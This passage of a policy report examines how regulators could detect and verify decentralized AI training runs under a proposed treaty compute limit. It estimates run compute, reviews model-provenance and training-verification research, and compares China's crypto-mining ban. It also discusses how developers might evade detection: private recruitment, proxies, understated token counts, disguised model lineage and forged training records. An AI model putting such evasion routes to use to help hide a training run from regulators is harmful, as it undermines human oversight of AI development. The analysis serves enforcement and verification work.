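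Announcements also serve as advertising, which is one reason to treat them with caution. BlockEden.xyz reports that the team that took over Covenant AI's subnet timed its trillion-parameter run to coincide with US regulators' review of a proposed investment fund based on TAO. A monitor should probably start watching when such an announcement appears, and measure the run's size from the activity that follows.

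### A dashboard that shows individual machines

Pluralis publishes more than the others during a run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's training system (unrelated to the policy database of the same name) and its largest run, Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens.

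Anyone could follow the run on a dashboard, which showed:

- the training loss, the speed of training and scores on standard tests
- the number, status and geographic distribution of the nodes
- live measurements from any individual node

Pluralis' *Running Agora* tells contributors to look for their node using their username from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An outsider could therefore follow a named account's machine during the run and might find the owner's other public work under the same name.

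Pluralis itself holds more information, including a database that lists each contributor's account, the nodes linked to that account and which part of the model each node worked on. A separate program records which nodes were present at each point in the run. An investigator with legal authority over the company could ask for all of this.

Contributors could probably see more than the public. The nodes found one another through a shared directory. Pluralis' monitoring program joined the network through the ordinary admission process and read that directory without doing any training. An investigator who volunteered a machine might have been able to do the same. Entries disappear soon after a node stops renewing them, so the investigator would have had to read the directory while the nodes were active. Pluralis has since tried a different way of coordinating nodes, so a contributor to a later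 run may see more or less.

By the rule of thumb, Pluralis-8B used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval under MIRI's treaty. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two other public runs, one in September 2025 and one in September 2026. They come to about 1.6 × 10²¹ and 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the treaty would not have restricted either.

### Measuring a network's speed from outside

Monitoring from public information already works well enough to show which open runs exist and roughly how large they are. Estimating how fast one is progressing is harder. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how to work out a run's computing from its hardware:

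**FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time**

Epoch AI prefers the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens when both are known, because estimating from a chip count usually requires guessing what share of their rated speed the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50% for large runs.

In December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still in training, Epoch AI put the "effective throughput" of Covenant AI's Templar network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed, the network would reach MIRI's limit in under two weeks:

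10²⁴ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 million seconds ≈ 13 days

The figure is almost certainly too high as a measure of work done. At that speed, all of Covenant-72B's training would have taken about six days, but the run had been going for 108 days when Epoch AI published its article. The run's average speed can't have been much above 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Anyone could have checked this at the time using the launch date and the token target from Covenant AI's progress report.

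The settings that Lidin and colleagues published later allow a better estimate. With 16.9 contributing nodes, 11.8 million tokens per node and 1,270 seconds per round, the average speed was:

16.9 × 11.8 million × 6 × 72.7 billion ÷ 1,270 ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Epoch AI's article doesn't explain how it arrived at the higher figure, but multiplying the 24.4 nodes that submitted updates in an average round by the rated 8-bit speed of eight B200s gives 8.8 × 10¹⁷. The published figure may therefore be the hardware's rated speed, which doesn't account for updates the scoring mechanism rejected or time chips spend waiting for data. Chips are also about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which Covenant AI used at least for the later fine-tuning.

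| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Templar, Epoch AI's published figure | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 13 |
| Templar, 24.4 servers at 30 to 50% of their 16-bit speed | 1.3 to 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 53 to 88 |
| Templar, tokens processed per round | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | about 170 |
| Pluralis-8B, from its reported 170,000 tokens per second | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | about 1,300 |

The difference between 13 days and 170 would matter a great deal to an inspector deciding how urgently to act. It also affects how Templar compares with the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI calls the network about 300 times smaller, but its figure for the data centres assumes that they achieve 30% of their rated speed. If the lower estimate for Templar is right, the network is more than 4,000 times smaller.

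A peak chip count can also overstate how much compute a run used. INTELLECT-1 had 112 H100s at its peak, and Import AI reports that they reached about 36% of their rated speed when spread across the world. At that speed, 112 chips working for the full 42 days would have done about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the 6 × 10²² that the run took. The run evidently had far fewer nodes most of the time. A monitor therefore needs to record the number of nodes throughout a run, which a live dashboard makes easy.

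Even the developers don't always have exact figures. Covenant AI estimated its token count from the number of active participants, the expected batch size and a correction for failed uploads, because participants could speed up their machines without telling anyone. When the company noticed these speedups, it gave participants less time per round. An outsider who knew these settings could make nearly as good an estimate as the company.

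Epoch AI's most confident category of estimates allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction. A run with a central estimate of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 1.7 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such an estimate is precise enough to show that a run like Covenant-72B needs approval, but not to prove that it stayed within the 10²⁴ limit.

### What a ban would do to openness

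All of this evidence exists because open training is legal and publicity helps the developers. Publicity attracts machines, lets contributors see that their nodes are working, and gives volunteers a place on a leaderboard. For projects that pay in tokens, it may also support the token's price. Developers also cooperate with outside researchers. Sami Jaghouar, who led the INTELLECT-1 paper, and Eugene Belilovsky, a co-author of the Covenant-72B paper, commented on Epoch AI's article before it came out. If such runs became illegal, the same pages would be evidence against the people who wrote them.

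Developers are therefore unlikely to keep running public dashboards under a ban. Those who obeyed it would stop training, and the rest would probably move to invitation-only channels. Investigators could still use old pages to work out who had the skills and hardware before the ban, but not to detect a new run.

Some developers would defeat their own purpose by training in secret. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay by the founder of Pluralis, describes the aim as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the large AI companies, and a secret model would hardly be publicly owned. But people with that aim might see a ban as a reason to carry on, and could release the model anonymously once it was trained.

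### Recruiting in private

A developer without enough machines would still have to find people who have them. How many people it needs depends mostly on the hardware. In Covenant-72B, a contributing node averaged about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a full round, so about 29 such nodes could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. One company might own that many servers and need no recruits. To do the same with consumer GPUs, a network would have to compute about 13 times as fast as the one that trained Pluralis-8B. With the same mix of machines, that would take more than 4,000 contributor nodes, and it is hard to see how anyone could find that many without advertising.

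Covenant-72B was a public run that paid participants, but fewer nodes took part than planned, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen its training schedule partway through. Long argues that networks that pay their members can gather far more computing power than volunteer projects, but a ban would make it risky to pay strangers on a public blockchain.

If recruitment fell, training would take proportionally longer, assuming the remaining nodes were equally fast. At Covenant-72B's pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 170 days. With half the nodes it would take about 340 days, and with a tenth of them more than four and a half years. How far recruitment would fall is uncertain. Other banned online communities are only a loose guide, because joining a secret training run means committing expensive hardware to an illegal project, while following a forum into a private chat takes little more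 than a new account.

Recruits also know about the run, and any of them could report it. Suppose each has a 2% chance of doing so, an invented figure, independently of the others. With 29 recruits, the chance of at least one report is about 44%. With 70, the minimum number that contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, it is about 76%. With 4,000, a report is nearly certain. Friends recruited for their loyalty would be less likely to talk than strangers. But the number of recruits grows as people leave and are replaced, and those who left a secret run would still know about it. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures in 40 days.

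Organisers of a private run would therefore have to choose between admitting strangers, some of whom might be working for a regulator, and relying on the few people they trust. Every node in Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model, so a single participant could have given investigators the model, the training settings and the storage addresses of the other nodes. A contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one of the model's seven parts and so could have revealed less, but could still have reported that the run existed and probably which other nodes were in it.

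## What does a released model reveal about its training?

A developer who kept a whole run secret may still publish the model at the end. Anyone can then download the checkpoint and find the model's exact size. But whether the run exceeded a legal limit in FLOP also depends on how many tokens the developer trained the model on, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer for that number.

### What the files contain

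A checkpoint consists mostly of the model's parameters, stored in large tables of numbers, plus a short settings file that software needs to run the model. Anyone can count the parameters by adding up the sizes of the tables. Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 entries and a width of 8,192, so its vocabulary table holds about 2.1 billion parameters. Its 80 layers make up nearly all of the remaining 70 billion. A developer can't understate this total, because the model wouldn't work with parameters missing.

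The files give only a rough idea of when a model was trained. Covenant-72B uses the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, so someone who found the files without a description could guess that training began no earlier than that. The upload date shows only that training had finished by then. The parameters don't show where the chips were, what type they were or how many tokens they processed. Developers often publish these details with the model, but outsiders can't confirm them from the files.

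### The standard estimate

The factor of six in the rule of thumb comes from counting operations. To process one token, the chips do about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For Covenant-72B this gives:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That would need approval under MIRI's draft treaty but is a little under half the treaty's limit. Lidin and colleagues then trained the model on another 14.8 billion tokens, mostly conversations and instructions, which added only about 1%.

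The rule counts only the computing that ended up in the model. Covenant-72B's scoring mechanism rejected about three in ten updates. If those updates took as much computing as the accepted ones, the nodes did about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, and a regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing behind rejected updates.

The rule also overestimates training compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, it gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman gives the reported figure as 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 18 times lower, because each token passes through only about 37 billion parameters. Outsiders can correct for this because the settings file describes how the model splits computation among its parameters.

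### If the developer's account is false

A model the size of Covenant-72B reaches 10²⁴ FLOP at about 2.3 trillion tokens, roughly twice what Covenant AI declared. A developer who used 2.4 trillion tokens but declared 1.1 trillion would publish files of exactly the same size as one who had used 1.1 trillion, and the estimate would wrongly put the run within the legal limit.

The model's ability is a poor way to check the declared figure. The table applies the rule of thumb to six models that Lidin and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice knowledge test.

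| Model | Parameters | Declared tokens | Estimated FLOP | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, unfinished) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
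| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Llama 2 70B used about 1.75 times as much computing as Covenant-72B and scored slightly lower. Consilience used more than three times as much as Llama 2 7B and did no better than guessing on the test's four-choice questions. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training choices explain most of the differences between Covenant-72B and the centrally trained models. A test score might reveal that a developer understated the computing a hundredfold, but not that they reported half the true amount.

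The estimate is also too high if the developer started from somebody else's model. Training an existing model of Covenant-72B's size on 50 billion more tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, far less than its size suggests. Under a pause, it would matter more if a developer secretly trained a new model and passed it off as an adapted old one, because MIRI's draft allows some further training of existing open models. An inspector would then need to know whether the model really descends from the one the developer named.

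### Testing whether one model descends from another

The most accurate tests compare the models' parameters directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently. Training starts from random numbers and the units in a layer have no natural order, so unit 50 in one model has no special connection to unit 50 in a model trained separately. Further training of an existing model changes its units but leaves them in place. The test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches fall in the same order.

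Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models that share Llama 2's design (210 pairs). It found all 69 related pairs, including one with a model trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of Llama 2's original training. Simple rearrangements of the parameters can defeat this test, so they built a second one that first lines up the two models' units. The second test gave near-zero values for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, and its values for 141 unrelated pairs spread out as chance would predict. However, it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee on false alarms.

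Matching a model to a legal parent wouldn't clear its developer, because the further training could itself exceed the limit. Training a model of Covenant-72B's size on 750 billion more tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over three times the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for further training, and the test would still match the model to its parent. The tests also classify a model as new if it started from its own random weights and was trained on another model's outputs. That is the right result for a compute limit, because somebody did carry out a new training run.

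Testers can compare a model's answers with another's even when the model is available only through an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same short random prompts and counts how often they predict the same next token. The researchers conclude that one model descends from the other if the two agree significantly more often than the tested model agrees with unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true matches. The researchers didn't try it against developers who deliberately disguise a model's origin.

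Separately trained models may agree because they learned from similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that such models can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant.

An inspector who didn't know the parent would have to compare the model with many candidates, which makes a false match more likely. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false match, 50 comparisons would produce at least one false match 92% of the time. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, found that several earlier tests failed this way as the number of candidates grew. Their method judges all the candidates together. It removes the closest one, then repeats until none of the rest stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it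 found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average. They tested at most 100 candidates and no model above 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model like Covenant-72B.

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that links a model to a particular training run. Models remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each piece of the run's training text and checks whether later pieces score higher. If the developer shuffled the text, an unrelated model would show this trend only by chance. For all but six of more than 40 adapted models, the probability of an unrelated model showing so strong a trend was at most about one in 100 million.

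The test needs the training text in its original order, which usually only the developer has. In a run over the internet, though, each node handles its own portion of the text, so an investigator who seized one node's records could in principle use them to show that an anonymously published model came from that run. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Checking a claimed training history

A developer who wanted to prove that a run stayed within the limit could hand over the run's full history. The simplest check would be to repeat the run, but this would take as much computation as the original, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check only part of the run.

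In proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records the data used between them. An inspector repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed how to forge records that pass this check, using less computation than honest training takes.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a check that takes less computing and covers every stretch of training. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen, so each saved checkpoint should do unusually well on the text the developer says came immediately before it. Their checks used as little as 1.3% of the computing in the original training and caught a wide range of known forgeries, but Choi and colleagues say the checks are not provably secure.

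Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that such memory tests can show that a model saw the declared text without ruling out that it also saw undeclared text. This gap matters for a computing limit because a developer who understates the token count has trained the model on undeclared text.

Liu and Sharma try to close the gap by recording evidence during training. At every step, software stores a compact fingerprint of the parameters and the data in a signed log, and it repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. If the developer secretly adds extra training, the fingerprints should stop matching. In tests on models with up to about 2 billion parameters, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. The practical version assumes that a developer can't tamper with a protected program on its own machines, which is a strong assumption if the developer is a government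 or is determined to cheat.

A full mathematical proof of every step would avoid that assumption, but Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes up to a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, proving one training step of Covenant-72B would take up to two hours, compared with 40 seconds to run the step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model that takes about two minutes to produce, but it certifies only how well the finished model performs, not how the developer trained it.

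All the methods for checking a model's training history need the developer's cooperation, and Liu and Sharma's has to run from the first step of training. These methods could help an honest developer get approval under MIRI's draft treaty, but they can't reconstruct the history of a model that turns up without records.

### When the evidence arrives

Covenant AI announced the finished Covenant-72B model 179 days after training began. At its usual pace, the run would have passed 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval, within about two days. A final checkpoint can help investigators establish who broke the rules, but a pause is meant to prevent the model from existing, and once the checkpoint is released, anyone may have a copy.

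Checkpoints published during training could reveal a run before it ends. Lidin and colleagues say that Covenant AI released intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one, but the release statement gives no dates. The title of the company's autumn 2025 progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, suggests that the first was out by then, so outsiders may have been able to download an early version months before the run ended.

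Consilience is a clearer case. Lidin and colleagues downloaded and tested a checkpoint while, by their account, the run was still going. The run had reached 1.2 trillion tokens and would not have crossed MIRI's limit until about 4.2 trillion, so a regulator who saw this checkpoint would have had time to act. Two dated checkpoints with token counts would also show how fast a run was progressing. But each published checkpoint gives the public a working copy of the model so far, and a developer breaking a ban would have little reason to publish any.

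### What a checkpoint can't show

No published test seems to show from a checkpoint whether its developer trained the model over the internet. Because the nodes keep averaging their updates, the run ends with one model, as a run in a data centre does. Covenant-72B has a standard design, and its test scores don't distinguish it from models trained in data centres either. The checkpoint also doesn't identify the participants, so investigators would need payment, rental or recruitment records to find them.

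If the developer never releases the model, outsiders have only indirect signs. A company might offer a service that performs better than any known model, and testers could check whether its answers match those of a known one. If they don't match, the service might use a new model or an old one whose origin the developer has disguised. Better performance doesn't prove a larger training run, because a developer can also improve answers by using more computation for each one. A group that kept the model for its own use would not leave even these signs.

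## Has hidden distributed computing been found before?

No government seems to have searched for a hidden training run yet. The closest precedent is China's ban on cryptocurrency mining, which made a large industry illegal within a few weeks in 2021. China's authorities could give orders to network operators, power companies and banks, so the ban shows roughly what a determined state can do with their records.

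Currencies such as Bitcoin rely on miners, whose machines guess answers to a puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next batch of transactions to the blockchain and earns new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, which researchers state in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. A small miner would almost never win alone, so most join a mining pool, which combines many miners' guesses and shares the rewards. Miners in a pool have to stay in contact with its servers, which made many of them traceable.

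### How China found its miners

China did 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining in April 2021, according to Cambridge University figures in TRT World's *US eclipses China as global hub for Bitcoin mining*. On 21 May, a Chinese central government committee promised a crackdown. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) reports that by 18 June the four provinces with about 90% of Chinese mining had all issued orders against it.

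The big mines were easy to find because they bought so much electricity. Officials in Sichuan had already spotted 26 suspected projects, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that they told power companies to cut off every mine and ordered local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation". Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of the year, which in theory would save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours annually. That averages about 17 megawatts per project, enough to run more than 1,000 of the servers that Covenant-72B's participants used.

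A national notice on 24 September then prohibited new mining projects and made local governments' record on curbing mining a factor in how Beijing judges their energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, an article from China's Science and Technology Daily, describes how agencies divided the work. Market regulators checked company registrations, power departments looked for abnormal electricity use, telecoms departments checked network traffic, and banks watched for unusual flows of money.

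Network traffic revealed the smaller miners. In October, the telecoms regulator in China's Jiangsu province reported 4,502 internet addresses that had taken part in mining, with 136.77 Mb/s of outgoing traffic connected to mining pools. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that about a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions. The miners used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, only 0.01% of the province's demand, which was too little to notice in the provincial total. Fortune explains that investigators can locate a miner from its connection to a pool, then trace it to an account with an electricity company. The regulator did not estimate how many miners it had missed.

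The neighbouring province of Zhejiang found 4,699 addresses in July and linked 183 of them to 78 state-owned entities, according to Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site. Inspectors then visited some of these entities. Of the 66 for which Forkast gives a result, 34 had chosen to mine and 32 had been "forced" to, which probably means somebody else had put mining software on their machines. The addresses had led inspectors to real mining, but in nearly half of these cases the machine's owner wasn't responsible for it. Investigators who traced a training run to a rented or hijacked server would face the same problem.

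The banks' contribution is harder to measure, because there seems to be no public figure for how many miners the authorities found through payments alone. Chinese police solved 259 cases of money laundering through virtual currency in 2021 and seized more than 11 billion yuan, according to Huanqiu, but these were not mining cases.

### How much mining survived

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the addresses that miners use to connect to a few large pools. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.11%, second only to the United States.

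The zero was probably wrong. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so Cambridge thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped and used foreign proxy servers to appear to be in other countries. As evidence that miners do this, the centre cites Germany and Ireland, which together appear to account for about 5% of the world total, although it knows of no significant mining in either. It suggests that by September the hidden miners felt safe enough to use proxies inside China.

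The world's total hashrate gives a rough check on this, since it includes hidden miners. TRT World reports that the crackdown initially cut it by 38%. If China had 46% of the total beforehand and miners elsewhere carried on as before, about a sixth of Chinese mining was still running, or 8 of those 46 points. That would have been about 13% of the remaining world total. The September figure was well above that, so it seems likely that some miners carried on in hiding while others switched their machines back on once the first inspections were over.

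The ban stopped most mining, at least at first. George and colleagues compared electricity use in the four main mining provinces with use in other provinces, before and after the ban. Consumption fell by about 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month across the four, or 0.59% of China's total. This evidence doesn't depend on the miners' apparent locations.

Despite its wide search for miners, Sichuan was the only one of the four where George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use. They suggest that miners may have moved to small dams that regulators couldn't see, or that the province may have enforced the ban more gently at first. Yunnan, which also has many dams, announced only in December, half a year after its ban, that it had stopped small hydropower stations from illegally supplying miners.

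Some of the mining also moved abroad. Chinese exports of mining equipment to the United States rose after the ban, and so did electricity use in the American states where miners were already concentrated. George and colleagues estimate that this offset 31 to 37% of the ban's effect on world electricity use.

Cambridge's country estimates stop in January 2022, at least in the version George and colleagues used. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, has since published its own estimates. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, these combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run. The two series therefore aren't strictly comparable.

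| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | Cambridge, in TRT World |
| July and August 2021 | 0% (probably wrong) | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 12% | Hashrate Index, in ForkLog |

Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* still ranked China third worldwide in bitcoin mining in late 2025, with about 145 EH/s. China's share of global hashrate then fell to 11.7% before rising to 12% in April 2026, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. AMBCrypto attributes a fall to enforcement in Xinjiang in December 2025, but the price of bitcoin had also halved, which made many older machines unprofitable everywhere.

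China's share of the world's mining has fallen, but the amount of computing its miners do appears to have grown. According to Cambridge, the world total had almost returned to its pre-ban level when it reached about 194 EH/s in December 2021. If the pre-ban total was around 200 EH/s, China's 46% came to roughly 90 EH/s. AMBCrypto puts China's hashrate at 120 EH/s in the second quarter of 2026. If both figures are about right, miners in China now do more computing than they did when it was legal. They probably use less electricity to do it, because newer machines make more guesses per unit of energy. As chips improve, it would likewise take less electricity to exceed a limit on training measured in FLOP.

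Even the fall in China's share wasn't entirely due to the ban. Michel Rauchs, who led Cambridge's work on digital assets, noted that the share was already dropping sharply before the June 2021 crackdown.

### Detecting mining from flow records

*Mining Trojan Monitoring of CERNET* outlines how NISL, a Chinese research group, looks for mining software on China's education and research network, using flow records from one of the network's nodes. The researchers keep a list of mining pools' addresses, which they update daily from records of which website names computers have looked up. They match the flow records against this list and count the mining traffic at each school and institution. The group gives no detection rate, and the method misses any pool that isn't on the list.

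*CryptoCatch* (2026) describes a method that can also find unlisted pools. The software first classifies a connection by how its traffic varies over time. If the connection looks like mining, the software sends the suspected pool the opening message that a Bitcoin, Ethereum or Monero miner would send. A real pool replies in a recognisable way because it has to accept new miners.

The developers report an F1 score of 0.99 for the classifier, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of miners found with the share of alerts that are correct. They also say that contacting the pools cut false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%. These percentages probably refer to the share of alerts that are wrong. If they referred to the share of innocent connections that set off an alert, even 5% would produce too many alerts to investigate in a search of a whole country. These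 are the developers' own figures, and other traffic classifiers have done much worse on networks they weren't trained on.

In an older study, *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019), nearly all the traffic that the detector mistook for mining of a particular currency came from miners of other currencies. That kind of mistake wouldn't matter to a regulator who wants to find every miner. Detection worked best on miners who didn't use a VPN, and VPNs hid miners better than they hid computers that only keep a copy of the blockchain.

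The second step in *CryptoCatch*, sending a test message to the suspected server, is the hardest to adapt to detecting training. Mining pools have to answer strangers in a public protocol, while the servers in a private training run can ignore anyone they don't recognise. Cloudflare, which stored Covenant-72B's updates, would answer an inspector's test message as it answers any customer, so the reply wouldn't reveal the training.

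### Mapping a network by joining it

Investigators can also learn who is in a network by joining it. The best-studied example is BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others. Servers called trackers give newcomers the addresses of computers that have the file. Anyone can query a tracker, so a researcher can collect these addresses without sharing anything.

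In *Spying the World from Your Laptop* (2010), Stevens Le Blond and colleagues used a single machine to collect 148 million IP addresses over 103 days. For 70% of the files they watched, they identified the address that first uploaded the file. Their method gives an address rather than a name, so someone who uses a proxy shows up as the proxy.

Investigators could map many open runs in a similar way, through the storage or directories their participants share. BitTorrent is exposed because its users want strangers to find them, and a run that recruits in public is exposed for the same reason. An investigator can't join a private run without an invitation.

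### Where mining and training differ

Dividing the Jiangsu totals by the number of addresses gives average figures for a hidden miner, which can be compared with those for a node in an open training run.

| | Average mining address in Jiangsu | Covenant-72B node |
|---|---|---|
| Average upload | about 30 kb/s | about 12.5 Mb/s |
| Electricity | about 2.4 kilowatts | up to 14.3 kilowatts per server |
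| Where the data goes | mining pools, many on published lists | Cloudflare, along with many other customers' data |
| Protocol | a few public ones | whatever the developer chooses |
| How the participant is paid | by the pool | in tokens on a public blockchain |

The training node uploads about 400 times as much as the miner, so all 4,502 Jiangsu addresses together sent about as much as 11 Covenant-72B nodes. Training would be much easier to find than mining if only volume mattered, but a miner's 30 kb/s connection stands out only to somebody who knows that it leads to a mining pool. Investigators can list the pools because there are few of them, they serve thousands of miners, and they need to be easy to reach. There is no such list for training, except for open runs that publish their storage addresses.

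Mining and private training also differ in payment. A miner earns money only by sending its guesses to a pool or a solved puzzle to the blockchain, so even a secretive miner has to use a public system. A private training run needs neither, since its owner may already have the chips and the reward is the model itself.

Central services can see a lot of both mining and distributed training. Cambridge could map mining across the world because a few pools agreed to share where their miners connected from. A cloud storage company that hosted a training run's updates would have a similar view of the run's nodes. But proxies can hide where customers really are, which made the pools' figures inaccurate and could do the same to the storage company's.

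Distant proxies add delay, however, which can make miners lose the race to add the next batch of transactions. Cambridge therefore expects miners to choose a proxy close by. Training with full copies of a model tolerates delay well, so its developers would have less reason to choose a nearby proxy, but they would have to send far more data through whichever proxy they used.

### What partial enforcement achieved

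China's ban on cryptocurrency mining worked mostly by closing large mines. The scattered miners that Jiangsu found by their network addresses used about 8 gigawatt-hours a month, roughly 1/600 of the fall in electricity use across the four main mining provinces. The AI equivalent of a large mine is a data centre, which governments can already find.

Closing large sites also frees their machines for other uses. George and colleagues studied a second change, in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining. Many miners switched their general-purpose GPUs to other currencies, which undid about 30% of the electricity savings. The researchers expect AI regulators to have similar trouble with hardware that can be moved and used for several purposes. A pause that closed data centres without tracking their chips could leave more of those chips with small operators.

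Whether leftover activity matters depends on the rule's purpose. Buterin's scheme would cut available computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two, so it would have to cut more than China did, and for longer. By the rough check above, China stopped about five-sixths of its mining in the first weeks, but by September it had 22% of the shrunken world total.

MIRI's treaty would be harder to enforce, because even one run above its limit would be a failure. About 29 Covenant-72B servers could complete a run at the limit in 100 days. At full load, they would draw about 415 kilowatts, or 4% of what Jiangsu's hidden miners used. A search that found 96% of a hidden group as large as Jiangsu's, measured by electricity, could therefore still miss enough servers for such a run.

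That comparison makes hiding look easier than it would be, because power is the easy part. A Jiangsu miner could work alone with one or two machines and earn money from the first day. The 29 nodes would need about $15 million in servers, all working on the same model for more than three months, and would gain nothing if inspectors broke up the group early.

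## Which runs would these traces miss, and what else could find them?

Training runs share no central point like the mining pools that revealed China's scattered miners, so what outsiders can see depends mostly on who is behind the run. The table compares the three kinds of run across the four traces and the records of companies that rent out or host machines.

| Evidence | Open run | Private run | State-backed run |
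|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes | Useful, because one participant's storage or directory can lead to the others | Weak as a search, because false alarms outnumber real nodes; useful with a lead | Very weak, because network operators answer to the government protecting the run |
| Rental and hosting records | Useful if participants rent, though the customer may not be the developer | Useful if the developer rents; no help if it owns its chips | Weak, because a government can use its own machines |
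| Payments | Strong if a public blockchain pays participants; weak if they are volunteers | Partial, because records name the buyer but look like ordinary business | Weak, because outside banks and auditors don't see the budget |
| Recruitment and dashboards | Strong, because the developer has to advertise | Weak, because invitations are private, though a recruit may talk | Weak, because a government can assign its own staff |
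| Released model | Shows the model's size, but not reliably how much text it was trained on | Nothing unless the developer publishes it, usually after the run | Nothing unless the government publishes it, which it has little reason to do |

A private run by a small, loyal group on chips it already owns could escape nearly all of these detection methods, as could a state-backed run on government hardware. Rahman's simulations suggest that developers who kept every site below the registration threshold could still exceed the training limits in existing and proposed rules, at extra cost.

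Kryś and colleagues describe this as an erosion of detectability. Governments have been able to assume that a large training run needs a large site, and that only a few companies own such sites. Using several sites doesn't always make a run hard to find. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centres, but both are well-known companies with large sites. Kryś and colleagues worry more about developers who split a run between cloud companies, and think that customer checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly to prevent it.

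Better measurements could make rental records more useful. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that looks for hidden training in chip telemetry, the ongoing measurements of what a chip is doing. The software is designed to resist evasion while protecting the privacy of law-abiding customers. But it needs access to the chips, so it can't help with machines that nobody has found.

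### Six countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
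| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
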